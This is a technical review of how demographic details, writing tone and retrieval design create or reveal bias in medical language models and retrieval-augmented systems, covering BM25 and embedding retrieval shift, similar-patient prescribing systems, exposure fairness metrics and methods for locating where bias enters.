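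The team repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same, to check that the rewrites had not changed the medical picture. The models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points on average across the changes of gender and tone. The physicians gained 0.8, but this comparison favours them because the team had removed the cases where their majority decision changed. The models' losses are still good evidence that the way a patient writes can change a model's recommendation when it should stay the same.

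The models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the changes often made this worse. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, however, models recommended less care when notes were stigmatizing. Tone can therefore shift recommendations in either direction, so a general instruction to be more or less cautious would not correct both errors.

### Why a doctor's doubt may carry extra weight

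A model may also give a statement more weight because a doctor made it. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave seven models the full clinical evidence for a case and then suggested a wrong diagnosis, which it attributed to either a clinician or a layperson. The clinician's suggestion lowered accuracy more for every model on every dataset. On one set of skin cases, average accuracy was 34.1% after the clinician's suggestion and 61.0% after the layperson's.

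On medical exam questions, the gap between the two conditions was larger for the four medical models (20.2 to 37.7 percentage points) than for the three general-purpose ones (4.5 to 14.5 points). When GPT-5-mini switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after the clinician's input, it chose the clinician's diagnosis 87.9% of the time.

Trusting a doctor over a layperson is usually sensible, but these models already had the evidence to reject the suggestion. *ROUNDS* tested an explicit wrong diagnosis, so its results don't show that a sceptical tone has the same effect. If it does, a phrase such as "claims to be in pain" would influence a model partly because a doctor wrote it, and the patient's account would be unlikely to outweigh it.

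## How a patient's demographic details change the literature retrieved

If a question to a RAG system mentions that a patient with chest pain is Hispanic, that word becomes part of the literature search, and articles about Hispanic patients may replace better articles about chest pain. This is retrieval shift, a change in the documents retrieved caused by a clinically irrelevant detail. It can affect the answer even if every article in the collection is accurate and the model itself ignores ethnicity.

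### How one word reorders a search

Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, explain the theory behind BM25, a widely used formula for matching words. It gives a document points for each query word it contains:

score = Σ IDF(q) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the query word q appears in the document, L is the document's length and L̄ is the average length in the collection. The settings k and b are usually 1.2 to 2 and 0.75. Each repetition of a word earns less than the one before, and long documents need more repetitions for the same score. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

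IDF(q) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that in a collection of a million articles, 200,000 contain "pain" and 5,000 contain "Hispanic". In an article of average length, one mention of "pain" adds 1.6 points to the score and one mention of "Hispanic" adds 5.3. With k at 1.2, "pain" can add no more than about 3.5 points, however often the article repeats it. The formula does not measure how much either word matters to the diagnosis.

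A single word can therefore change the ranking. In another invented example, an article on the patient's symptoms scores 12, and a less relevant article about Hispanic patients scores 9. Adding "Hispanic" to the query gives the second article 4 more points, so it now ranks first with 13. Words such as "man" and "woman" should have less effect because they are so common in medical articles. "White" could match "white blood cells" if the software ignores capital letters.

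The order of the retrieved articles matters most near the cut-off. *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026) describes a medical system that collects 128 candidates with BM25, re-ranks them by meaning and gives the model the top eight, so an article that slips from eighth place to ninth never reaches the model.

Other retrievers compare the texts' vectors, also called embeddings, usually by cosine similarity:

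cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors for the query and the document point in the same direction, and 0 if they are at right angles. Adding a word to the query changes its vector. The table shows an invented example in which each vector has only two numbers, the first for chest pain and the second for Hispanic ethnicity.

| Query | Similarity to an article on chest pain (1, 0) | Similarity to a survey of Hispanic patients that covers chest pain (1, 1) |
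|---|---|---|
| "Chest pain" (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| "Chest pain, Hispanic" (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and usually no single number represents ethnicity. They can also favour literal word matches, according to *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026). Some systems run both kinds of search and merge the rankings, as *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) does for biology papers. Merging won't cancel the shift if the added word moves both rankings in the same direction.

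### Irrelevant articles in place of useful ones

*Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, provides the most direct evidence. It uses MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions that each describe a patient and offer four answers. The researchers changed the patients' demographic details in test-set questions, then gave the edited questions to three medical RAG systems and two language models without retrieval.

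The RAG systems were much more sensitive to the changes, although the paper's abstract does not quantify the gap. The retrieved documents also changed substantially. Articles that matched the patient's demographic group but had no clinical relevance frequently replaced relevant ones. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) also reports significant disparities in how consistent retrieval was across demographic versions of a question.

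We should expect any RAG system to be somewhat more sensitive to small changes in a question than a model working alone, because changing one word can replace several pages of retrieved text in the prompt. Answers that vary more are less reliable, but this doesn't show that one group receives worse answers than another.

A retriever normally returns the same documents for the same query, so random variation is unlikely to explain the shift. But as in Purkayastha and colleagues' tests, the shift might come from adding words to the query, whatever group those words name. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, offers a useful control. Besides changing the patient's gender, it replaces one Black woman's name with another, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If that swap changed the retrieved documents as much as changing the patient's race did, race would not explain the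 shift.

A test outside medicine suggests that the type of detail matters. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) added 21 demographic details to online comments and used three small models with retrieval to classify the comments' sentiment. The additions caused up to a third of the consistency checks to fail, and racial details were the main cause. If the extra words alone had caused the failures, details about age or gender should have caused about as many.

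### Why a balanced collection is not enough

Retrieval shift persisted in the ICML study even without strong demographic imbalance in the collection. The researchers conclude that the root cause is how the retriever represents text. If they are right, adding articles about under-represented groups will not fix the problem.

Even if a collection has 5,000 articles about each of four ethnic groups, a query that includes "Hispanic" or "Black" will bring up articles about that group, which can displace the article on the symptoms. The search works best when the query doesn't mention the patient's ethnicity. If doctors state ethnicity more often for Hispanic patients than for White ones, Hispanic patients will still get worse results.

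Rebalancing has two opposite effects with BM25. Adding 15,000 articles about Hispanic patients to the collection of a million articles would lower the score for one mention of "Hispanic" from 5.3 points to 3.9, but four times as many articles could then get those points.

The collection still matters because it determines what the retrieved documents say. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) tested six general-purpose models and found that the slant of the retrieved documents was the main influence on bias in the output. Stereotyped documents increased the bias, and documents with the opposite slant reversed it. Better research on a neglected group would therefore help when ethnicity is relevant to the question, but searches could still retrieve that research when ethnicity is irrelevant.

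The ICML researchers also tried filtering the retrieved documents with a classifier, but this only partly reduced the effect. One likely reason is that a filter can't add relevant articles that the search missed. They call instead for retrieval representations that stay the same when demographic details change.

### A comparison that found no new disparity

A 2025 workshop paper from NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, seems to contradict these results. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* tested one model, GPT-4o Mini, with and without retrieval, on 300 pairs of questions that differed in the patient's gender and 300 that differed in ethnicity. All the pairs were based on MedQA and chosen so that the correct answer stayed the same. The team tried BM25 and MedCPT, a medical retriever that uses embeddings, on textbooks and on StatPearls, a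 collection of clinical reviews.

Without retrieval, the model's first answer was right 69–71% of the time across the demographic versions of the patient. Retrieval raised accuracy to the low-to-mid 70% range and introduced no new disparity between groups.

The two papers draw different conclusions about retrieval, but both sets of results could be right. The ICML study measured how much answers and documents changed, while the NeurIPS study compared accuracy. If changing the patient's ethnicity in 300 questions made 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, a fifth of the answers would change but accuracy would stay the same.

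The NeurIPS study could also have missed a moderate gap. With 300 questions in each version and accuracy near 72%, a difference would have to exceed about 7 percentage points to be significant under the study's statistical test. The test also treats the two versions as unrelated sets of questions, which wastes information. Suppose 25 answers went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right, a loss of 5 points. This loss would not be significant under the study's test (P is about 0.18), but it would be under a test that compares each question with its altered version (P is about 0.01).

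The collections may also explain some of the difference. Textbooks and clinical reviews mostly cover one disease at a time, so they may contain few passages about a single ethnic group that could displace better ones in the results. Research papers often focus on one population, so a demographic word in the query can match more passages.

The evidence that retrieval makes medical answers less stable is stronger than the evidence that it makes them less accurate for a particular group. To settle whether it reduces accuracy for some groups, researchers could report the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups as well as how many answers changed. *Who Benefits from RAG?* (2026) calculates that gap with and without retrieval, but for non-medical writing tasks.

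### Questions in African American Language

A query's dialect can signal a patient's identity without naming a race. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) compared how retrievers handled health questions in African American Language, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation, and in White Mainstream English. Each retriever searched 112,165 replies from doctors on an online health service for the one that originally answered the question.

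In the first test, software rewrote each of 4,999 mainstream questions three times in African American Language. The second test compared 647 real questions that a classifier linked to the dialect with 659 mainstream ones. The table shows how much lower the mean reciprocal rank was for African American Language. For example, the gap would be 0.05 if the right reply fell from first place to second for one question in ten.

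| Retriever | Rewritten questions | Rewritten, adjusted for vocabulary | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.077 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.091 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

All six retrievers did worse on questions in African American Language in both tests, although the gap for BGE on real questions was not statistically significant. Using software to translate the questions into mainstream English did not close the gap.

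The rewritten questions probably overstate the effect of dialect. One begins "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored", which doesn't read like natural speech, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting adds noise. The doctors also replied to the original questions and may have repeated some of their wording, which would make the originals easier to match to the replies. The real questions avoid both problems, but their topics differ. Words such as "periods" and "baby" were more common in the African American Language set, so some of that gap may reflect harder topics.

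Tang and colleagues argue that the bias goes beyond vocabulary, because the gap barely shrank when they adjusted for how typical each question's words were of either dialect. But BM25 matches only words, and its gap also remained after the adjustment, so the adjustment can't have removed the whole effect of vocabulary. The embeddings provide better evidence. A simple classifier could use them to identify the dialect of the rewritten questions almost perfectly, and in most layers of the models they held information about dialect that the individual words did not. The retrievers could therefore respond to dialect itself, but this evidence doesn't show that they do.

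Swapping or deleting race labels would neither reveal nor remove this gap, because the dialect stays in the patient's own words.

### Which diseases embeddings link to which patients

If an embedding model places "woman" close to certain diseases, adding the word to a query can move the search towards them. Gray and Wu (2025), in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, measured such links in six language models. They built on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of diseases with two sets of words for people. For a disease w and word sets A and B, the association is:

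s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

Here a and b are the words in each set. WEAT subtracts the average association of the second set of diseases from that of the first, and divides by the standard deviation across all the diseases. Gray and Wu's version, SD-WEAT, pools the words for people and runs 100 tests, each with two randomly chosen pairs of words. The score is the standard deviation of the 100 results, so it is high if the result depends heavily on which words the test draws. SD-WEAT can also handle more than two ethnic groups at once.

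The table shows results for three of the models on all seven benchmarks. BERT is a general model, while BioBERT and BioGPT were trained on biomedical papers. A dagger marks P < 0.05.

| Benchmark | BERT | BioBERT | BioGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions at least 99 times as common in one sex | 0.537 | 0.727† | 0.912† |
| Conditions at least 3 times as common in one sex | 0.555† | 0.608† | 0.596† |
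| Conditions about equally common in both sexes | 0.938 | 0.558 | 0.447† |
| Drug side effects reported more often in one sex | 0.264 | 0.603 | 0.341 |
| Finnish and Ashkenazi Jewish hereditary diseases | 0.343 | 0.844† | 0.647 |
| Conditions with different rates in Black, Hispanic and White people | 0.637 | 0.868† | 0.823 |
| Control: sex-specific conditions and ethnic words | 0.700† | 0.652 | 0.466 |

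BioBERT's results look medically sensible. It linked sex to conditions that differ between the sexes, but showed no significant link for conditions that don't. BioGPT did show a significant link for conditions that don't differ, which could mislead a search. However, Gray and Wu ran 42 tests, so about two would reach significance by chance even if there were no links. The size of a score is also hard to interpret, since BioGPT's 0.447 was significant but BERT's 0.938 on the same benchmark was not.

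A standard deviation doesn't show which group a model links to which disease. Gray and Wu checked this for BioBERT by mixing in words such as "rock" and "sky", and found that "woman", "she" and "her" had the strongest links to conditions that mainly affect women. They tested words in isolation and ran no searches, so their results make the ICML explanation more plausible but don't show how often such links change the documents retrieved.

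Even an accurate association between a demographic group and a disease can harm some patients. Breast cancer is at least 99 times as common in women as in men, so the association may improve a literature search about a woman with a breast lump. If the patient is a man, including the word "man" in the search could make it less likely to find the articles his doctor needs.

### When the search should change

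Some details about a patient ought to change the search. For example, a search about a urinary infection in a pregnant woman should return evidence on which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy. *Retrieval-augmented generation for generative artificial intelligence in health care* argues that retrieval could reduce bias by finding research on a patient's sex or ethnic group that the model would otherwise leave out. Tang and colleagues likewise accept that a patient's background can be a reason to retrieve different documents, and give sickle cell disease as an example.

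This is a good objection to making a retriever ignore demographic details altogether, as a literal reading of the ICML proposal would require. It is a weaker objection to the study's main finding, because the articles that displaced useful ones were clinically irrelevant. A study of Hispanic patients is good evidence only if it covers the right condition.

Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, *EQUITRIAGE* excludes cases where the demographic detail matters, in its case pregnancy and testicular, ovarian, prostate and cervical complaints. A retriever could pass an audit with these exclusions and still fail to find pregnancy guidance for a patient who needs it. A second test would have to check that the retriever finds the right documents when the detail is relevant, much as Wang, Phan and colleagues propose for language models' answers.

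A patient's race does not always help the search, even for sickle cell disease. If the question already states the diagnosis and asks how to treat severe pain, the word "Black" adds nothing useful and could lead the search to retrieve articles about other conditions in Black patients instead of guidance on pain relief.

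## How records of similar past patients shape an answer

Some systems show the language model how doctors treated similar past patients, rather than results from a search of the medical literature. For example, *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) prompts the model for a treatment plan "based on similar historical cases".

### Prescriptions based on similar patients

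Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-RAG*, built a system of this kind for recommending drugs. They wanted to avoid what they call majority bias, where the model simply repeats the drugs that were most common among the retrieved patients. The language model first drafts a prescription from the current note and up to three earlier visits. The system then works in four stages:

1. The model picks up to two specific symptoms or conditions from the note, and the system retrieves up to seven similar patients for each.
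2. The model lists the drugs that these patients seem to have received for that particular problem, and leaves out routine ones.
3. It revises the draft. By default it keeps the patient's existing drugs. It adds a drug only if the similar cases clearly support it, and removes one only if the current note documents a problem, such as a side effect.
4. It writes a summary that explains the prescription to the doctor.

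The third stage makes it harder for a drug to enter the prescription just because it is popular, but it can also preserve a gap in care. If a patient has never received a drug she needs, and similar patients didn't receive it either, no retrieved case will support adding it.

Huh and colleagues tested PACE-RAG on Parkinson's patients at a Korean hospital and on MIMIC-IV. They treated the drugs that doctors had prescribed as the correct answers and scored the system by F1, which accounts for both missed and wrong suggestions. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, PACE-RAG scored 80.8 on the Parkinson's patients, while repeating each patient's last prescription scored 80.1. The difference was larger on MIMIC-IV, where the scores were 47.2 and 40.6.

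Three Parkinson's specialists also compared 30 of PACE-RAG's answers with those of TreatRAG, a simpler system that also uses records of similar patients. They preferred PACE-RAG in 43% of comparisons and TreatRAG in 31%. This is better evidence of quality than the F1 scores, because the specialists could prefer an answer that differed from the recorded prescription.

PACE-RAG did badly when a patient had no earlier medication on record. On MIMIC-IV, its F1 was 56.3 for patients with a medication history and 4.8 for those without one, compared with TreatRAG's 24.7 for patients without one. Chung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ARMED*, reran PACE-RAG and found a similar drop, from 52.7 to 7.2. Their own system, which searches again with narrower queries if the first search finds too few close matches, scored 54.6 with a history and 45.1 without. The weakness therefore comes from PACE-RAG's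 design, and similar-patient retrieval can avoid it. Patients from a group with less access to care are more likely to arrive without a history, so this kind of failure would affect them more often.

### When seven of ten similar patients were undertreated

Suppose a patient has a broken leg and severe pain, and the system retrieves ten past patients with the same injury and pain. Doctors gave three of them adequate pain relief and the other seven too little. The records are accurate and the matches are good, but the evidence favours undertreatment. A model that copies the most common treatment will recommend too little pain relief. A model that recommends each treatment as often as it appears in the records will do so 70% of the time.

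Copying the most common treatment can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose doctors undertreated 40% of past patients in group A and 70% in group B, and the search returns ten random past patients from the current patient's group. The model recommends undertreatment if at least six of the ten were undertreated, which has a 17% chance of happening for a patient in group A and an 85% chance for one in group B. The gap between the groups grows from 30 points in past care to 68 points in the model's recommendations.

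The calculation assumes that the search returns only patients from the same group. The search could do this to some extent even if the notes don't mention race. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) describes a simulation with MIMIC notes about 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients. The researchers removed explicit mentions of race and invented a treatment that eligible Black patients received less often. They trained a simple statistical model to predict who received it. A 10-point gap in the treatment produced a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10 points.

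The notes must therefore contain indirect clues to race. But the simulated gap shrank because the model could infer race only imperfectly. The model also learned from past decisions instead of retrieving cases, so a search that matches notes on their wording might pick up the same clues or barely respond to them.

### A table in place of similar patients

Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Population Priors as Structured Retrieval for EHR Medication Set Prediction*, kept the rest of PACE-RAG but replaced the similar patients with a table. For each diagnosis d and drug class a, the table gives the share of past admissions with that diagnosis in which the patient received the drug:

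p(a | d) = n(d, a) / n(d)

Here n(d) is the number of admissions with the diagnosis, and n(d, a) is the number with both the diagnosis and the drug. The system averages these shares over all the patient's diagnoses, then divides by the drug's share of all admissions so that very common drugs don't fill the list. For a patient with one diagnosis, a drug given in 60% of admissions with that diagnosis and 50% of all admissions would score 1.2. A drug given in 10% of admissions with that diagnosis and 1% of all admissions would score 10. The system passes the 30 highest-scoring drug classes to the language model.

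The table raised F1 from 30.3 to 33.8 on 1,004 MIMIC-IV admissions, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. The gain was largest for admissions with only one or two diagnoses, where F1 rose from 18.4 to 23.8, although there were only 43 of these. PACE-RAG scored much lower here than in the original study, but Agarwal and colleagues used a different model and prepared the data differently, so only the comparison within their study is informative.

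A table also changes how undertreatment affects the model. In the broken-leg example, suppose group A makes up 80% of patients with the injury, and doctors gave adequate pain relief to 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The table would show 54% for everyone, so a patient in group B would no longer get worse evidence than a patient in group A with the same diagnosis. A table would offer little protection for a disease that occurs mostly in the undertreated group, as sickle cell disease does in the United States, because the pooled figure would be close to that group's own low rate.

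The table is easier to check than a set of retrieved patients because an auditor can look up the counts behind each suggestion. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that those counts reflect historical prescribing, which may vary between patient groups, and call for a fairness analysis before anyone considers using the system.

### Who appears among the retrieved records

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG*, measured which patients' records a search returns. They used 4,485 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, sampled to preserve the demographic mix of the full set of 59,652. For each summary, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, had to identify the patient's main procedure from four options, with the three wrong ones drawn at random from the procedures in ICD-9.

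The system used BM25, a word-matching formula, to find similar patient summaries. It gave the model the current patient's summary and, from each similar patient's record, only the title of the main procedure. For a patient with pneumonia who needed a ventilator, the titles might include "Endotracheal Intubation". Accuracy rose from 0.80 without retrieval to 0.92 with five records, then fell to about 0.90 with more.

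The team also measured exposure, the share of retrieved records that comes from each patient group. They used attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, write as:

AWRF = Δ(ε, p)

Here ε is the share of the reader's attention that each group's records receive, p is the target share, and Δ measures the distance between them. Lunardi and colleagues gave every retrieved record equal attention because a language model takes in the whole prompt. They used each group's share of the collection as the target. If 57% of the records in the collection are about men and four of five retrieved records are, the plain difference is 0.80 − 0.57 = 0.23. On this scale 0 is ideal, but some studies, such as *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026), reverse it so that 1 is fairest.

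| Attribute and largest group | AWRF, 5 records | AWRF, 25 records | AWRF, 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (57% male) | 0.324 | 0.257 | 0.221 |
| Insurance (54% Medicare) | 0.218 | 0.120 | 0.082 |
| Religion (38% Catholic) | 0.181 | 0.081 | 0.038 |
| Ethnicity (80% White) | 0.172 | 0.084 | 0.052 |

These values overstate the bias, because a handful of records can rarely match the makeup of the whole collection. If the system drew five records at random, the difference for sex would still average about 0.18. If it returned only records of patients of the same sex as the current patient, the average would be about 0.49. The actual value of 0.324 is about halfway between, so the search did favour one sex, presumably the patient's own. BM25 may be matching words such as "she" and "his", which are common in discharge summaries.

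Some of this matching is medically sensible. For a man with prostate cancer, five records about men would score 0.43 on AWRF, though all five might be good choices. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so a search that matches patients on diseases of old age will also match them on insurance. AWRF can't distinguish such cases from unfair ones because it ignores relevance. Raj and Ekstrand warn that using such measures alone may make rankings worse.

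### Drawing records at random

To even out exposure, Lunardi and colleagues drew records at random, with better matches more likely to be drawn. They adapted the method from Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, where the probability of drawing record d next is:

P(d) = exp(s_d^α) / Σ exp(s_j^α)

Here s is a record's rescaled search score, and the sum covers all records not yet drawn. At α = 0, every record is equally likely to be drawn, and as α rises, the draw becomes more like an ordinary search. The team tried four values of α and drew 100 sets of records per patient for each combination of α and number of records. In the table, each range gives the accuracy for men first and women second.

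| Search | Accuracy, 5 records | Accuracy, 100 records | AWRF for sex, 5 records | AWRF for sex, 100 records | AWRF for ethnicity, 5 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.324 | 0.221 | 0.172 |
| α = 8 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.89 | 0.287 | 0.165 | 0.171 |
| α = 4 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.88 | 0.199 | 0.070 | 0.167 |
| α = 2 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.74 | 0.176 | 0.043 | 0.166 |
| α = 1 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.73 | 0.175 | 0.040 | 0.166 |

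With α at 1 or 2, retrieval was useless or harmful. A hundred loosely related records lowered the model's accuracy from 0.80 with no records to 0.73.

Lunardi and colleagues consider α = 4 with more than five records the best compromise and call the loss of accuracy negligible. But the error rate rises from 8% with the best ordinary search to about 12%, which is about 50% more errors. That increase is hard to justify if the exposure gap does no harm.

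The search sorted patients only slightly by ethnicity, at least when White patients are compared with everyone else. With five records, even the most random setting lowered AWRF only from 0.172 to 0.166, so nearly all of the original value came from the small number of records. With 100 records, where chance matters less, it fell from 0.052 to 0.035. The search sorted patients much more by sex. If doctors in the past had undertreated women, a search like this would be more likely to reproduce that than undertreatment based on race.

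### Unequal exposure, equal accuracy

The ordinary search was about equally accurate for every group, despite the differences in exposure. The gaps in accuracy were around 0.01 and generally not statistically significant. With five records, accuracy was about one point higher for women than for men. Random drawing had little room to narrow these gaps, and those for sex and insurance stayed at 0.02 or below.

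The goal of equal exposure comes from settings where being shown is a benefit. Kim and Diaz give the example of companies that sell running shoes, which lose out if search results omit their pages. A past patient gains nothing when a system retrieves her record, so in medicine exposure matters only if it changes the answer for the present patient.

There is evidence from outside medicine that the examples in a prompt can change a model's bias. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, asked GPT-3.5 to predict from personal details whether people had high incomes. Without examples, it predicted high incomes for women at 41% of the rate for men. This rose to 65% with examples split evenly between the sexes, and to 68% with examples only of women. In a further test, relabeling the men in the examples as women, and changing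 nothing else, raised the figure from 51% to 59%.

Such labels couldn't affect Lunardi and colleagues' model, because it received only the titles of similar patients' procedures. Their task would also hide most undertreatment, because the correct answer is the procedure that the patient underwent, and a discharge summary usually describes the treatment. If doctors failed to offer a woman a cardiac catheterization, the correct answer is whatever they did instead. The wrong options were also random, so many were probably easy to rule out. Equal accuracy on this task suggests that hospitals could use such a system for coding without disadvantaging one of these broad groups, but it is weak evidence about treatment advice.

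Even a treatment task can fail to show the harm if the model's answers are scored against what doctors did. The table uses the broken-leg example again, in which doctors undertreated 40% of group A and 70% of group B.

| Model | Agreement with the record, group A | Agreement with the record, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the most common treatment in the patient's group | 60% | 70% |
| Recommends adequate pain relief for everyone | 60% | 30% |

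The first model recommends too little pain relief for everyone in group B, yet it appears slightly more accurate for that group. The second recommends proper pain relief for both groups but appears to have a 30-point accuracy gap. The F1 scores for PACE-RAG and its variants have the same weakness because they measure agreement with past prescriptions, which were not always ideal. In the Korean data, about 24% of the drug pairs doctors prescribed were potentially harmful combinations. A better test would have doctors judge what each patient needed without seeing what the patient received.

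On such a test, exposure could matter a great deal. If the records retrieved for a patient in group B came from both groups in proportion to their numbers, 54% would show adequate pain relief, compared with 30% if all came from group B. Random drawing brings the retrieved records closer to that proportional mix, so it might help more in a treatment task than it did in the coding task. It would still bring in less relevant records, and AWRF would not show whether the benefit outweighed the loss of relevance, because it doesn't account for the treatments in the records.

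The accuracy results also don't rule out gaps in smaller groups. All the data come from one Boston hospital, and the team combined all the minority groups within each attribute. Asian patients made up about 3% of the sample, or roughly 135 of the 900 or so people in their combined group. If the model's accuracy were six points lower for them than for the rest of that group, the combined figure would fall by less than one point.

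The team tested only one search method and one language model. A stronger model might identify most procedures from the summary alone, so retrieval would add less. It might also be better at ignoring irrelevant records, in which case drawing records at random would reduce accuracy less than it did here.

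## Which patient groups are affected, and whether the source is to blame

If a clinical language model with a search tool gives worse advice about one group of patients, the cause could be the documents it searches, the search or the model. If the model gives the same bad advice without the documents, improving them would achieve little.

### Four runs that locate a bias

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one irrelevant detail, such as the patient's race, and counting how often the model's answer changes under different conditions. The rates in this table are invented.

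| What the researchers do | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question again, with nothing changed | 3% |
| Change the detail, with no source | 5% |
| Change the detail, but keep the retrieved documents the same | 7% |
| Change the detail and let the system search again | 15% |

The 3% is random variation. Without a source, the rate is 5%, which suggests that the model itself responds to the detail. Adding the same documents for both versions of the patient raises the rate to 7%, perhaps because one of the documents contains a rule that mentions race. The search causes the rise from 7% to 15%, because the only further change is which documents it returns. Most of the problem in this example is retrieval shift, so replacing the language model would probably fix little of it.

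The test needs many questions. Even with 1,000 in each run, the difference between 5% and 7% could be chance, though the jump from 7% to 15% would be clear.

Researchers should also measure random variation separately with and without the source, because it depends on how the system runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero on four models run on their own computer. Three of them then gave the same answer every time, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the disagreement between runs in their main model. Some models are too unstable to test. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) excluded a small version of MedGemma because its predictions matched across repeated runs in only 3.7%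 of cases.

Testing how a model responds to harmless rewording requires paraphrasing the question, not just repeating it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the gender swap gave no evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

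Controlling for the effect of rewording also weakens some earlier findings. When Yang, Levy and colleagues reanalysed the MedPerturb data on gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect significantly larger than that of rewording. They did find clear gender bias with the same method when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so the method can detect bias.

A reworded query can also retrieve different documents. If harmless rewording changed 14% of answers when the system searched again, the 15% in the table would suggest an unstable search more than racial bias. None of these rates shows which patients do worse.

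Most published studies cover only parts of this test. *DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) attempts something similar for chest X-ray systems that combine several tools, breaking down unfairness by where it enters the system.

### What the reviews count

*Evaluating and Addressing Demographic Disparities in Medical Large Language Models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 22 of the 24 studies it reviewed found bias, including 15 of the 16 that looked at gender and 10 of the 11 that looked at race or ethnicity.

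They warn that researchers publish negative results less often, which could make bias look more common than it is. Suppose every study that finds bias is published, but only one in five of those that find little or none. The two published studies that found little or no bias would then represent ten, and the true share of studies finding bias would be 22 of 32, or 69%.

The figure for race is also hard to reconcile with the review's descriptions of the studies. The review names three that found no significant racial difference, one in the tone of the text, one in diagnostic accuracy and one in diagnosis. Some of the other studies have little to do with patient care. In one, GPT-3.5 used more words about assertiveness and achievement in recommendation letters for men than in letters for women.

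*Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) reviews 38 studies and calls bias pervasive. It attributes the bias to both data and models, but "data" here means training data, so both kinds count as the model's own bias, not as bias inherited from a supplied source. None of the 38 studies directly assessed bias that arises once a model is in use.

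Only seven of the 251 studies of medical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reviewed in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) explicitly examined bias.

### Two studies with no source

In a September 2026 test by Purkayastha and colleagues, a phrase about race and sex changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. The test used no outside documents, so any bias in its results came from the models.

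It is unclear how much of the 20.3% is bias, because the temperature was 0.7 and some answers would have changed anyway. In one case, the text described "a 45-year-old white male" and then a 25-year-old woman with double vision. MedGemma's answer changed for the White man and for all three women, but not for the Black or Hispanic man. The contradictory description may explain this pattern at least as well as racial bias does.

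The study's rates for individual models are also puzzling because they average 36%, while the overall rate is 20.3%. They range from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so the individual rates must measure something different from the overall rate.

In a 2025 study, researchers prompted seven open models to write 140,000 synthetic health records covering 20 diseases, then compared the patients' demographics with real US figures. Men are about 52% of Americans with high blood pressure, but they made up 96% of the patients with that condition in one Llama 2 model's records. One Qwen model made 97% of its multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with a true figure of 76%. Across the seven models, the share of Hispanic patients was 12 percentage points too low on average.

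The models had no patient records or papers to draw on, so this skew is also their own. It doesn't show that they would treat these patients differently, and they are now old models. But if a developer added records generated by these models to a search collection, another model could retrieve them and inherit their bias.

### The evidence for each group

| Patients | Likely harm | Evidence from language models | Has a study shown that a source causes it? |
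|---|---|---|---|
| Racial and ethnic minorities | Less treatment | Many studies with mixed results | Partly: searches change answers, but harm to one group is unproven |
| Women | Less pain relief and lower priority | Many studies, often without a rewording control | No |
| Transgender and nonbinary people | Symptoms blamed on identity or mental illness | Little | No |
| People with stigmatized conditions | Less intensive treatment | Consistent, but from few cases | Yes, for the wording of notes |
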